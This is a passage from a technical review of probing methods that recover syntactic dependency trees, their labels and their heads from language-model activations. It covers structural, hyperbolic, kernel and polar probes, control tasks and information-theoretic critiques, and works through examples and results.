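Squaring removes the problem because of Pythagoras's theorem. Put three words in a chain at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Each link has a squared length of 1, and the squared distance between the two ends is 1 + 1 = 2, as the tree requires. To build any other tree, put the root at the origin and place each remaining word one unit from its head, along an axis that no other link uses. For "The cat chases the mouse" this gives:

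| Word | Head | Position |
|---|---|---|
| chases | none | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| cat | chases | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| The | cat | (1, 1, 0, 0) |
| mouse | chases | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| the | mouse | (0, 0, 1, 1) |

The two articles differ by 1 in all four coordinates, so their squared distance is 4, which is also the number of links between them. In general, a path of *m* links consists of *m* perpendicular steps of length 1, so the squared distance between its ends is *m*. A tree of *n* words has *n* − 1 links and therefore needs at most *n* − 1 dimensions. Coenen and colleagues call this a Pythagorean embedding and note that the mathematician Hiroshi Maehara arrived at a version of the result independently.

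The square is also the lowest power that works for every tree. With a lower power, the directions from a head to its dependents must all be more than a right angle apart, and only a limited number of directions can meet that condition. With a power of 1.5, for example, a head can have at most four dependents. Powers above 2 also work for every tree, but Coenen and colleagues know of no simple description of the shapes they produce.

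In a space of many dimensions, two directions chosen at random are nearly perpendicular, so a network would not need a separate axis for each link. If each word were placed at distance 1 from its head in a random direction, all the squared distances would be approximately right. Each word's position would then depend only on where its head is, so a model could build the arrangement one link at a time without first computing a layout for the whole sentence. This makes it plausible that training would produce the geometry, but it isn't evidence that BERT produces it this way.

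BERT's geometry differs from the ideal, in which every link has a squared length of 1. When Coenen and colleagues applied Hewitt and Manning's probe to layer 16 of BERT-large, the average squared length ranged from about 1.2, for relations such as the one between a verb and its particle ("give up"), to about 2.5, for relations such as the one between a passive verb and its auxiliary. Prepositions were closer than expected to the words they relate to. These differences need not change the recovered tree, because the spanning tree depends only on the order of the distances. But the differences between relations were systematic, and Coenen and colleagues suggest that BERT's geometry has a quantitative side that dependency grammar lacks.

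### Other ways to measure the distance

Straight-line distance after a linear map may not best match what the model encodes, so several teams altered the probe. Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, split the map into a rotation and a separate stretch along each axis. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces*, measured distances in a curved space. White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, kept the linear map but used a kernel to transform the distances non-linearly. The table compares each variant with the same team's figure for the original probe.

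| Variant | Model and language | Original UUAS (%) | Variant UUAS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal (Limisiewicz and Mareček) | BERT-large, layer 15, English | 82.3 | 82.5 |
| Hyperbolic (Chen and colleagues) | BERT-base, layer 7, English | 79.8 | 83.7 |
| Hyperbolic | BERT-large, layer 16, English | 81.7 | 85.9 |
| Kernel (White and colleagues) | Multilingual BERT, final layer, English | 58.0 | 62.8 |
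| Kernel | Multilingual BERT, final layer, Basque | 58.4 | 61.0 |
| Kernel | Multilingual BERT, final layer, Tamil | 48.5 | 57.0 |

The orthogonal probe barely changes the score. In principle it shouldn't change it at all, because any matrix *B* is equivalent to a rotation, a stretch along each axis and a final rotation, and the final rotation doesn't affect distances. Separating the first rotation from the stretch shows which directions matter, because most of the stretching factors shrink to zero during training. It also makes the probe somewhat less prone to memorising. When Limisiewicz and Mareček trained both kinds of probe on randomly generated trees, the correlation between estimated and random distances fell from 0.24 to 0.22 with the orthogonal version, and the correlation for depth fell from 0.21 to 0.14.

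They then trained one shared rotation for several tasks at once, with separate stretching factors for each. Besides syntax, the tasks included word position and a hierarchy of word meanings (a dog is a kind of animal). At layer 16 of BERT-large, syntactic distance used 126 directions and distance in the meaning hierarchy used 131, with none in common. Syntactic distance shared 23 directions with distance in word position, which used 70. According to them, these directions overlap because grammatical links can often be predicted from word positions. This leaves open how much of the probe's success depends on word order. The separation between syntax and word meaning was weaker in the first layer and almost gone in the last.

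With a penalty that favoured using few directions, a probe for depth reached a correlation of 0.82 using a single direction, compared with 0.86 without the penalty. Each word's position along that direction is therefore enough to rank the words of a sentence fairly accurately from the root down.

The hyperbolic probe makes a larger difference. In hyperbolic space, volume grows exponentially with distance from the centre, just as the number of nodes in a fully branching tree does with depth. Chen and colleagues mapped activations to 64 dimensions, then into a ball with this geometry, and compared squared hyperbolic distances with tree distances. The gains were larger for longer sentences and for relations that tend to span more words. On word vectors without context, the hyperbolic probe did slightly worse than the original, at 25.8% against 26.8%, so it is not simply a better parser. When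 Chen and colleagues gradually flattened the space, the probe's scores converged on those of the original.

"Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces" argues that flat space has too little room for trees. That is true of ordinary distances, but the structural probe uses squared distances, which let 64 flat dimensions represent any tree of up to 65 words exactly. A lack of room therefore can't fully explain why the hyperbolic probe does better. Mapping activations into curved space also lets that probe treat points near the centre differently from points near the edge, which no linear map can do, and this may suit BERT's activations for reasons unrelated to trees.

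White and colleagues claim more than their experiment supports. Their best kernel, the radial basis function, replaces the squared distance with

$$d^2 = 2 - 2\exp\left(-\frac{\|B(h_i - h_j)\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where *σ* sets the scale. This improved UUAS in all six languages they tried, by 2.6 points in Basque and 8.4 in Tamil at the extremes, with no additional weights. They conclude that BERT encodes at least part of its syntax non-linearly. Yet the formula rises steadily with the ordinary squared distance, so it leaves the order of the distances unchanged. A linear probe with the same *B* would rank every pair of words identically and produce exactly the same tree. The better links were within reach of a linear map all along, and the kernel helped training to find it.

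A likely reason, according to White and colleagues, is that the new distance levels off at 2, so training gains little from moving words that are already far apart and concentrates on those that are close. That suits UUAS, which depends on direct links, but not the correlation over all pairs, which fell in English, Finnish and Korean. The linear probe they used for comparison may also have scored lower because it is defined with ordinary distances, not squared ones.

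Their explanation of why this kernel works is more speculative. Attention also exponentiates a product of transformed vectors, and the two formulas are nearly the same when the vectors have equal length. BERT might therefore store syntax in a form that attention can easily use. However, they probed activations from the final layer, which feeds no further attention. They answer that each layer only adds to the previous one, so the last layer should resemble those below it.

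Most of this evidence comes from English, but the probe has also been used on other languages. Vigneaux and colleagues list among its successors a 2020 study by Chi, Hewitt and Manning that looked for universal grammatical relations in multilingual BERT. White and colleagues tested six languages, including Korean and Turkish, and found that distances carry information about links in languages with very different grammars. Their scores for multilingual BERT are much lower than those for BERT-large, probably in part because they used the final layer rather than the layers where syntax is easiest to recover.

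### How the tree takes shape across layers

A probe fitted to one layer shows only what that layer encodes. *Derivational Probing* (Someya, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) used a series of probes across layers to find out which parts of a tree appear first. It distinguished the frame of a sentence (the main verb and its direct dependents) from the links inside each phrase. In "The film received positive reviews from critics", the frame links "received" to "film", "reviews" and "from". The inner links join "the" to "film", "positive" to "reviews" and "critics" to "from".

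A model might build the links within phrases first and then join the phrases together, begin with the frame and fill in the details, or do both at once. To test these possibilities, Someya and colleagues sampled 50,000 single-clause sentences from Wikipedia, with trees from an automatic parser, and used 40,000 for training. For each layer, they fitted a structural probe to a weighted average of the activations up to that layer, then calculated UUAS separately for the frame and for each type of phrase.

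They summarised the results as an "expected layer", an average of the layer numbers weighted by how much the score improved at each:

$$E[\ell] = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell \, \big(S(\ell) - S(\ell-1)\big)}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \big(S(\ell) - S(\ell-1)\big)}$$

Here *S*(*ℓ*) is the UUAS using layers up to *ℓ*. Suppose the score for a group of links starts at 50% and rises to 70%, 80% and 90% over three layers. The improvements are 20, 10 and 10 points, so the expected layer is (1 × 20 + 2 × 10 + 3 × 10) / 40 = 1.75. A group whose score improves later has a higher expected layer.

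In BERT-base and BERT-large, the frame had the highest expected layer in all four sentence types studied, which suggests that these models build trees from the bottom up. In GPT-2 small and medium, the frame and the inner links had similar expected layers, so they seemed to develop in parallel.

The BERT result may have a simpler explanation. In the example above, each inner link joins neighbouring words, while the links in the frame span one, two and three words. If lower layers mainly connect words that are near each other, the frame will appear in later layers even if the model does not distinguish phrases from clauses. Vigneaux and colleagues found that deeper layers were more likely to recover long links and took this as support for the bottom-up account, but it fits the simpler explanation equally well. A test that separates the two explanations would need sentences in which some inner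 links are longer than those in the frame.

Someya and colleagues also looked for a connection with behaviour by giving both BERT models 1,000 pairs of sentences, such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes" and the same sentence with "avoids". BERT-base gave the grammatical version a higher probability in 984 pairs and BERT-large in 983. The frame tended to form earlier than usual when BERT-base failed and later than usual when BERT-large failed. Someya and colleagues infer that assembling the frame too early or too late leads to errors.

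That inference is based on 16 failures in one model and 17 in the other, and the two models' results point in opposite directions. The error bars show how much the results varied when the team retrained the probe five times, not how much they varied between sentences. Whatever caused the wrong answers could also have caused any difference in timing. The study is better evidence about the order in which links become recoverable than about why a model makes agreement errors.

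### What distance leaves out

Distance can't show which of two linked words is the head, but depth can. Limisiewicz and Mareček trained a probe on BERT-large to predict both, then combined the predictions into directed trees. The probe found the correct head for 77.5% of words and scored 80.9% when direction was ignored, so depth correctly oriented nearly all the links that distance recovered.

Distance and depth don't identify the grammatical relation between two linked words, but BERT's attention weights contain information about it. Coenen and colleagues trained a linear classifier to identify the relation from the attention weights between the two words in every layer of BERT-base. It chose correctly among 30 relations 71.9% of the time.

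Müller-Eberstein and colleagues extended probing to labelled trees in *Probing for Labeled Dependency Trees* (2022). Diego-Simón and colleagues describe that probe as more intricate and modular than their polar probe. They say the polar probe performs equally well using distance and direction in a single map.

They also checked whether the original structural probe happens to separate the relations, using layer 16 of Llama 2, Mistral and BERT-large. They measured how often two links with the same label point in more similar directions than two links with different labels, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. The figure was 80% for the raw activations and 74% after the structural probe's map. Fitting a map to distance alone thus makes the relations harder to tell apart.

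## Direction as a code for the type of link

The directions between words carry some information about labels even when a probe is fitted only to distances. Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020), in *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, found this in a version of BERT trained on 104 languages. They fitted structural probes to trees in 11 of those languages, subtracted each dependent's mapped vector from its head's, and plotted 100,000 of the resulting difference vectors in two dimensions. These vectors fell into clusters that largely matched the labels of Universal Dependencies, although neither the model nor the probe had been given any labels. English and French vectors with the same label shared a cluster.

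The clusters reflected word order and word class as well as grammar. Adjectives that came before their noun clustered separately from those that came after it, as did definite articles at the start of a sentence from those elsewhere. Phrases such as "in the morning" mostly clustered with subjects when they came early in the sentence and with objects when they came later. Chi and colleagues describe this part of their study as qualitative and warn that plots of this kind can mislead.

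Their clusters and the later finding that a structural probe's map makes labels harder to tell apart can both be true. A label may have several tight clusters that point in different directions. A plot will then show clear groups, even though two links chosen at random from that label will often point different ways. The polar probe of Diego-Simón and colleagues is trained to give each label a single direction.

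### The angular loss

Diego-Simón and colleagues began with an angular probe, a linear map trained on directions alone. For a link from head *i* to dependent *j*, let *s* = *h<sub>j</sub>* − *h<sub>i</sub>* be the arrow between their activations. The probe turns this into *Bs*, and training adjusts *B* to make the following loss as small as possible:

$$A(B) = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{s, s' \in \Omega} \big( \cos(Bs, Bs') - y_{s,s'} \big)^2$$

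Here Ω is a set of links taken from many sentences, and *y* is 1 if two links have the same label and 0 if they don't. The loss is zero only if links with the same label all point the same way and links with different labels are at right angles.

Suppose two subject arrows from different sentences have a cosine of 0.8, and one of them has a cosine of 0.3 with an object arrow. The first pair adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 to the sum and the second adds 0.3² = 0.09. Two subject arrows that point in opposite directions would add (−1 − 1)² = 4, the largest possible penalty. This is how the probe learns to mark the head. If every arrow in training runs from head to dependent, a reversed arrow stands out by its negative cosine. (The paper's formulas run from dependent to head, which gives the same cosines. In their 2025 follow-up, Diego-Simón and colleagues added a factor of 1 or −1 to each arrow to make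 the orientation explicit.)

The structural loss compares all pairs of words within a sentence, linked or not. The angular loss covers only linked words, but it compares links across sentences. It can therefore be low only if subjects have something in common across sentences.

### From one map to a labelled tree

The polar probe trains a single map on both losses at once:

$$\min_B \; E(B) + \lambda A(B), \qquad \lambda = 10$$

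where *E*(*B*) is the structural loss. After training, the probe needs a reference direction for each label. It gets one by averaging the mapped arrows of all training links that have the label *c*, which gives a vector *V<sub>c</sub>*. For a new pair of linked words, the predicted label is the one whose average is most nearly parallel to the arrow between them, whichever way the arrow points:

$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_c \big| \cos\big(B(h_j - h_i), V_c\big) \big|$$

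The sign of that cosine shows which word is the head. Suppose the arrow from "cat" to "chases" has a cosine of −0.85 with the average subject arrow, 0.10 with the average object arrow and 0.05 with the average determiner arrow. The subject cosine is the largest in absolute value, so this is a subject link. Its negative sign means the arrow runs backwards, from dependent to head, so "chases" is the head.

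To parse a whole sentence, one first builds the minimum spanning tree from the squared distances, then finds the label and head of each link. Because each link is handled separately, the result may break the rules for a dependency tree. For example, the formulas allow two neighbouring links to make the same word a dependent, which would give it two heads.

### What the probe recovered

Diego-Simón and colleagues trained the probe on 11,827 sentences from the English Web Treebank, in batches of 200, for 30 passes through the data. They then scored 10,000 links from the test sentences by AUC (area under the curve). This is the share of comparisons in which links with the same label are more alike in direction than links with different labels, and chance would give 50%.

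| Where the arrows come from | AUC for labels (%) |
|---|---|
| Polar probe on a randomly initialised model | 50 |
| Structural probe | 74 |
| Raw activations, no probe | 80 |
| Polar probe | 95 |

The score of 50% shows that the probe can't create the directions by itself. It had the same number of weights and the same training sentences, but it found none in a model that had not been trained on text.

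LAS is stricter because it also requires the right link and the right head. All three main models scored highest at layer 16, which is two-thirds of the way up BERT-large and halfway up the other two.

| Model | Number of layers | LAS at layer 16 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 24 | 70.2 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 32 | 62.9 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 32 | 60.6 |

Across the layers of Llama 2, the polar probe's LAS was around 90% higher than the structural probe's, but the structural probe was not trained to separate labels. A fairer comparison is with the linear probe from *Probing for Labeled Dependency Trees*, which Müller-Eberstein and colleagues applied to 13 languages. The polar probe only matches the linear probe, so its main advantage is a simpler description of the geometry.

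Diego-Simón and colleagues write that syntactic trees are "fully represented" in this subspace. Distance and direction together do cover links, heads and labels, but the recovered links are often wrong. In Llama 2, more than a third are wrong in some respect. Even at BERT-large's rate of 70.2%, a sentence with ten links would be entirely right only about 3% of the time if errors were independent (0.702<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.03). Errors in real sentences tend to occur together, so the true share is probably higher, but many of the recovered trees must contain mistakes.

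BERT-large did best despite being the oldest and smallest of the three. A likely reason is that BERT uses the words on both sides, so each word in a link can affect how the other is represented, whereas in Llama 2 only the earlier word can affect the later one. Diego-Simón and colleagues also tested several sizes of GPT-2 and Pythia, as well as BERT-base and Llama 3, and concluded that the code becomes more precise in "the latest frontier models". But BERT-large's lead over Llama 2 shows that age and size are not the only factors. The conclusion also doesn't extend to the leading models of late 2026, which are far more capable than any in the study.

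The small gap between Llama 2 and Mistral may be due to chance. Diego-Simón and colleagues report no error bars because, according to the checklist published with the paper, they lacked the computing power to train each probe several times.

They also varied the probe's output dimension. On Llama 2, whose activations have 4,096 dimensions, LAS was highest at about 128. Structural probes also stop improving at around 64 to 128 dimensions. So the labels fit into roughly as many dimensions as the distances, and far fewer than earlier theoretical work on tensor products suggested a full tree would need.

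The polar probe matched the structural probe's UUAS, so adding the angular loss neither improved nor worsened the recovery of unlabelled links. UUAS could have risen if knowing a link's label helped to find it, or fallen if the two losses competed for the same dimensions.

### Could it be parts of speech?

The raw activations scored 80% without a fitted map. Diego-Simón and colleagues think this is probably because words of the same part of speech lie close together in the activation space. If nouns are in one region and determiners in another, arrows from nouns to determiners will all point roughly the same way, even if the activations encode no grammar beyond word classes.

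The same explanation could account for much of the polar probe's own score. Imagine activations that record only the part of speech, with one axis each for verbs (*V*), nouns (*N*), determiners (*D*) and adjectives (*A*). The arrows would then be:

| Link | Arrow from head to dependent |
|---|---|
| Determiner | *D* − *N* |
| Adjective | *A* − *N* |
| Subject, when it is a noun | *N* − *V* |
| Object, when it is a noun | *N* − *V* |

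In the raw space, the determiner and adjective arrows have a cosine of 0.5 because both start from a noun. A linear map could put these two arrows and the subject arrow at right angles to one another, since none of the three is a weighted sum of the others. A trained map would separate these labels better than the raw activations do, even if the activations encoded only parts of speech. The rise from 80% to 95% could therefore come partly from fitting a map to the same word classes.

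The other two baselines don't settle the question. The structural probe's map was fitted to distances, so its score of 74% is weak evidence of what a map fitted to labels could get from word classes. The randomly initialised model has no learned word classes, so it could fail whether the trained model's code is for parts of speech or for grammar. A more informative control would be a polar probe trained on word vectors without context, or directly on part-of-speech tags. Chi and colleagues used a similar baseline for their plots, a multilingual BERT with random layers but trained word vectors, and its clusters were much less coherent than the real model's. This suggests that the word vectors alone are not enough, although the random layers may also have blurred the information in them.

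Subjects and objects are the best evidence against a pure part-of-speech code. Their arrows in the table above are identical, but when Diego-Simón and colleagues plotted subject, object and determiner links after applying the polar probe's map, each of the three pointed in its own direction, so something besides word class must separate subjects from objects.

In English that could be word order, since subjects usually come before the verb and objects after it. It could also be the form of a pronoun, as in "he" and "him". A probe that used only the parts of speech and which word came first could label most English links correctly. It would fail on "the mouse that the cat chases", where both nouns come before the verb. Such cases are a small part of ordinary web text, so an average over that text can't show how the polar probe handles them.

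In *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks*, Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues (2023) replaced the content words of annotated sentences with others that occur in the same syntactic context, which produced grammatical nonsense. When they tested the labelled probe of Müller-Eberstein and colleagues on these sentences, it kept most of its accuracy and lost less accuracy on labels than on links. This is evidence that the labels don't depend on familiar combinations of words. But each new word had the same part of speech as the old one, so the test doesn't rule out that the probe relies on parts of speech.

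Word cues also matter when the same probe is applied to meaning. In *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026) found fairly high label scores for descriptions of family trees, even in shallow layers. They attribute this to the gender of the names. A name like Amelia, for example, makes it easier to tell "mother of" from "father of".

### The same links in nested sentences

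Natural sentences vary in too many ways at once to show whether a label keeps its direction when the structure around it changes. Diego-Simón and colleagues therefore constructed 100 sentences with a clause and a further phrase nested inside, and compared them with simpler versions:

| Version | Example | Words from "book" to its verb |
|---|---|---|
| Short | The book fascinates my teacher | 1 |
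| Relative clause | The book that the boy reads fascinates my teacher | 5 |
| Long-nested | The book that the boy besides the car reads fascinates my teacher | 8 |

The main clause has the same words and links in all three. When they used the polar probe's map to plot its words, the layout was "virtually identical" whether the sentence contained only the relative clause or the full nested structure. They also report that the probe identified labels robustly inside and outside the main clause. They take this as support for a systematic coordinate system, in which a subject link looks the same wherever it occurs.

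Part of this consistency is guaranteed because Llama 2 and Mistral don't use later words to compute a word's activations (although the paper describes the activations as depending on the whole sequence). "The book" comes first in every version, so its activations are identical in all three, however well the model represents grammar. For these models, the test is informative only for the words after the nested material, especially "fascinates", which must be positioned correctly relative to a subject up to eight words back. In BERT-large, later words can change the activation of "book", so its consistency is not guaranteed.

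The plots also show only the two dimensions with the most variation, so words that seem to coincide may still differ in the others. The nesting is mild, since even the longest version has only a short phrase inside its relative clause, not a second relative clause. The result supports abstraction across one level of embedding, but in the same group's larger tests in 2025, the probe often attached a verb to the wrong noun.

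### What an exact polar code can hold

The two losses can't both be zero for most sentences. This follows from the published formulas by simple arithmetic and is not a result from the 2024 paper.

If the structural loss is zero, every link has a squared length of 1. If the angular loss is also zero, all links with the same label point the same way and different labels are at right angles. Each label then has one fixed step of length 1, along an axis of its own, and every word lies one such step from its head. For "The cat chases the mouse", with axes for subject, object and determiner, the positions are:

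| Word | Position (subject, object, determiner) |
|---|---|
| chases | (0, 0, 0) |
| cat | (1, 0, 0) |
| The | (1, 0, 1) |
| mouse | (0, 1, 0) |
| the | (0, 1, 1) |

The two articles differ by 1 on the first axis and 1 on the second, so their squared distance is 2, although they are 4 links apart in the tree. The path between them goes back along one determiner link and forward along another, and these steps cancel. In the Pythagorean embedding of the same sentence, each link had its own axis, so no steps cancelled.

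The minimum spanning tree is still correct here despite the error, because all four links have a squared length of 1 and every other pair is at a squared distance of 2 or more. Every label and head is also correct.

The same cancellation causes a worse error in "old red car". Both adjectives depend on "car" with the same label, so they lie at the same point, one adjective step from "car". The squared distance between them is 0, though they are 2 links apart. The spanning tree joins the closest pair first, so it links "old" to "red". It then connects only one of them to "car", and the other true link is lost. The false link can't be labelled, because an arrow of length zero has no direction.

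A position in an exact polar code records how many steps of each type lead from the root to a word, but not their order. In "Cats and dogs eat and birds sing", Universal Dependencies makes "cats" the subject of "eat" and attaches "dogs" to "cats" as a conjunct (a word joined by "and"). It also attaches "sing" to "eat" as a conjunct, with "birds" as the subject of "sing". The path from the root, "eat", to "dogs" is a subject step and then a conjunct step. The path to "birds" has the same two steps in the opposite order, so both words land on the same point, although four links separate them.

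The general rule follows from adding up the steps along a path. For each label, subtract the number of steps taken against its direction from the number taken along it, and call the result *a<sub>c</sub>*. Then:

$$\text{squared distance} = \sum_c a_c^2$$

A label that occurs once on the path correctly contributes 1. One that occurs twice should contribute 2, but it contributes 0 if the two steps cancel and 4 if they add up. Any path with a repeated label contains a stretch where only one label repeats, and it occurs exactly twice, so at least one pair of words is off by exactly 2. An exact fit is therefore possible only if no path in the sentence uses the same label twice, which rules out ordinary English sentences with two articles.

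Diego-Simón and colleagues describe a related limit in their 2026 work on meaning: a polar code in flat space can't exactly represent relations whose order matters, such as "mother of the father" and "father of the mother", or relations that hold among many members at once. They gave "sibling of" no direction of its own because three sisters are all siblings of one another, and no single arrow can lead from each to both of the others.

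### How a trained probe can compromise

Since an exact fit is impossible, training has to settle for something in between. The spanning tree sets a limit on that compromise. Take two dependents of the same head, with arrows of length *a* and *b*, where *b* is at least as long as *a*. The tree is right only if the two dependents are farther from each other than either is from the head, which requires:

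$$\cos\theta < \frac{a}{2b} \leq \frac{1}{2}$$

So the two arrows must be more than 60 degrees apart, even if they have the same label. Different lengths wouldn't help if the arrows for "old" and "red" pointed the same way. Yet the angular loss is lowest when the angle between them is zero.

A code can still satisfy the tree and show the labels if each arrow has two parts. All links with the same label share one part, while the other belongs to a single link and is at right angles to everything else. Suppose the shared part accounts for 0.4 of each link's squared length and the individual part for 0.6. Two links then have a cosine of 0.4 if their labels match and 0 if they differ. The table compares this mixed code with the exact polar code.

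| Pair of words | Links apart | Exact polar code | Mixed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two articles in "The cat chases the mouse" | 4 | 2 | 3.2 |
| "Old" and "red" in "old red car" | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| "Dogs" and "birds" in "Cats and dogs eat and birds sing" | 4 | 0 | 2.4 |
| "Lid" and "honey" in "the lid of the jar of honey" | 2 | 4 | 2.8 |

Every distance moves closer to the truth, and all these pairs are now farther apart than linked words, which are at distance 1. The spanning tree is therefore correct in all four examples. The labels also remain easy to read, because averaging over many links cancels out the individual parts and leaves the shared direction. Each arrow has a cosine of about 0.63 with the average for its own label and about 0 with the averages for the others.

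In this invented code, any two links with the same label are closer in direction than any two with different labels, so the AUC would be 100% even though same-label links are about 66 degrees apart. The polar probe's AUC of 95% therefore means only that links with the same label are usually closer in direction than links with different labels. They need not be nearly parallel, as they would be if each label had a single fixed step.

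Two published results fit a mixed code, though neither proves it. An exact polar code would lose a link whenever a head had two dependents with the same label, but the polar probe's UUAS was no worse than the structural probe's. The loss might be too small to notice, though, if such cases are rare in web text. An exact code also needs only one dimension per label, or 37 for Universal Dependencies, but the probe did best with about 128. A mixed code would need the extra dimensions for its individual parts, but they could also help for other reasons, such as reducing noise or allowing one label to cover several kinds of link.

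The weight of 10 on the angular loss affects how far the compromise leans towards labels. Suppose that both losses are averages over pairs and that a treebank has ten equally common labels. A map that put every link at right angles to every other could reproduce all the distances, but one pair of links in ten would share a label and have a cosine of 0 instead of 1. The angular loss would be 0.1, or 1 after weighting, which equals the penalty for getting every tree distance wrong by one link. The weight therefore pushes the map strongly towards shared directions, and a different weight could produce a different geometry from the same activations. Diego-Simón and colleagues say they chose 10 because it gave the best balance between the two aims, so the balance is partly a property of the probe and not of the language model.

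### Limits of the 2024 study

One limit that Diego-Simón and colleagues list is that they tested only English, and other languages may call for different kinds of tree. Chi and colleagues offer some reason to expect the approach to carry over. When they fitted a structural probe to ten languages and tested it on the eleventh, it recovered 70.4% of links on average, compared with 76.8% for a probe fitted to the test language itself. Their clusters also mixed arrows from different languages. Both findings concern multilingual BERT, and neither involves the perpendicular directions that the polar probe is trained to find.

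The method is also supervised, so it can find only structure that annotators have already marked in a treebank. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that an unsupervised probe might uncover structures that nobody has thought to look for. One candidate comes from multilingual BERT, where words of negation such as "not" formed their own cluster, although Universal Dependencies labels them as ordinary adverbs. A polar probe would be trained to merge that cluster with the other adverbs.

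The study is also limited to dependency trees, whose smallest units are words. Phrase-structure grammars would give different trees to test, and words have internal structure, as in "un-friend-ly".

The last limit is the assumption of flat space. Diego-Simón and colleagues speculate that hyperbolic space might suit syntax better, as it did when Chen and colleagues measured distances in BERT. Curvature could help with some of the cases above. In a curved space, a subject step followed by a conjunct step generally leads to a different place from the same steps in reverse, so "dogs" and "birds" would no longer have to coincide. Curvature wouldn't help with "old red car", because two steps with the same starting point, direction and length end at the same point in any smooth space. The two adjectives would need different directions or lengths to stay apart, and then the label alone would no longer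 determine the step.

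## Separating grammar from its statistical correlates

A probe can score well without finding grammar if it has learned the task from its training labels and uses the activations only to identify each word. It can also rely on correlates of grammar, such as word order and common word pairs.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested how much a probe can learn by itself by training the same probe again on labels with no linguistic content. Their control task for parts of speech randomly assigns each distinct word one of 45 tags, which it keeps wherever it appears, so "cat" might always be an adverb. A language model can't have learned these tags, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. The control task for dependency links randomly assigns each distinct word one of three rules, which attach it to itself,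 to the first word of the sentence or to the last. If "cat" gets the last-word rule, it attaches to "mouse" in "The cat chases the mouse".

Selectivity is the accuracy on real labels minus the accuracy on random ones. The table gives results for the first layer of ELMo, with each probe at its default settings.

| Task | Probe | Real labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
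| Parts of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Parts of speech | Neural network, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Dependency links | Bilinear (one weight matrix scores each pair of words) | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency links | Neural network, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

The neural network learned random attachments slightly better than real ones, so its 92.3% accuracy on real attachments is poor evidence that ELMo encodes dependency links. For parts of speech, it was 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe but far better at memorising. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points.

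Selectivity can also change how two sets of activations compare. A linear probe for parts of speech had a selectivity of 31.4 on ELMo's second layer and 20.6 on an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors, although its accuracy was nearly the same on both (96.6% and 96.3%). Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe relied less on word identity in the trained layer and more on something ELMo had learned.

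Using a control task to assess a probe assumes that the control score measures the probe alone. But the same linear probe scored 71.2% on random tags with ELMo's first layer and 65.2% with its second, so the score also depends on the activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) makes the general objection that if the score depended only on the probe, it should be the same for any activations. The prompt-based probe in that study scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones, although another experiment in the study had suggested that the probe was highly selective.

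Structural probes, which apply one linear map to every word, are less prone to memorising. Limisiewicz and Mareček found that such a probe fits random trees poorly.

A greater problem is that a probe can rely on a general correlate of grammar, which control tasks can't detect. Suppose activations encoded only each word's part of speech and position. A probe could use this information to predict many grammatical links, but it would do badly on random labels because it couldn't distinguish nouns such as "cat" and "mouse". It would therefore be highly selective even though the activations didn't encode the links themselves. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, goes too far when it takes high selectivity to show that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property".

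Researchers can instead design a control for a particular correlate. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for position. Its probes predict whether patching in an activation from a model's chain of thought will succeed, and patching succeeds more often with activations from early in the chain. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes at the study's main layers beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they must have used more than position.

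One could test the polar probe similarly by shuffling labels only among links that have the same two word classes, word order and linear distance. If the probe did no better with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, those cues would be enough to explain its score.

### The information was in the sentence all along

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) define probing as estimating the mutual information between the activations and the labels. They reject the distinction between a representation that encodes grammar and a probe that has learned the task. They also show that, under their definition of probing, the answer is known before anyone trains a probe.

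Their proof has two steps. BERT computes its activations from the sentence *S*, and processing can't add information about the labels *T*. And because two different sentences practically never produce identical activations, one could in principle work back from the activations to the sentence. That is also processing, so the sentence can't contain more information than the activations do:

$$I(T;S) \;\geq\; I(T;\mathrm{BERT}(S)) \;\geq\; I(T;S)$$

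The first and last terms are the same, so all three must be equal. The argument doesn't depend on training, so a network with random weights would contain just as much information about syntax, provided it also gave different sentences different activations. Yet Hewitt and Manning's probe recovered far more links from BERT-large than from an untrained network, so that gap must reflect something other than the amount of information.

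If the amount of information in a representation were all that mattered, researchers should use the most powerful probe available, because a weak probe underestimates that amount. Pimentel and colleagues therefore trained 50 neural networks for each estimate and kept the best. They compared multilingual BERT with fastText, whose word vectors ignore context, in 11 languages. BERT's estimated information about parts of speech was higher in only five languages. Its estimated information about dependency labels was higher in all 11, but the largest gain, in English, was only 12% of the total uncertainty about the labels.

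That figure understates BERT's contribution. Before the probe has any input, the label of an English link has 4.48 bits of uncertainty. Fixed vectors for the two linked words reduce this to 1.00 bit, and BERT's activations reduce it to 0.45. Context thus removes more than half of the uncertainty that the words leave.

Even so, the words alone remove 78% of it, without their order or the rest of the sentence. This matters for the polar probe because its 95% AUC for labels was also measured on links that annotators had already identified. Much of that score could come from which two words are linked, although a linear map might extract less from fixed vectors than a deep network does.

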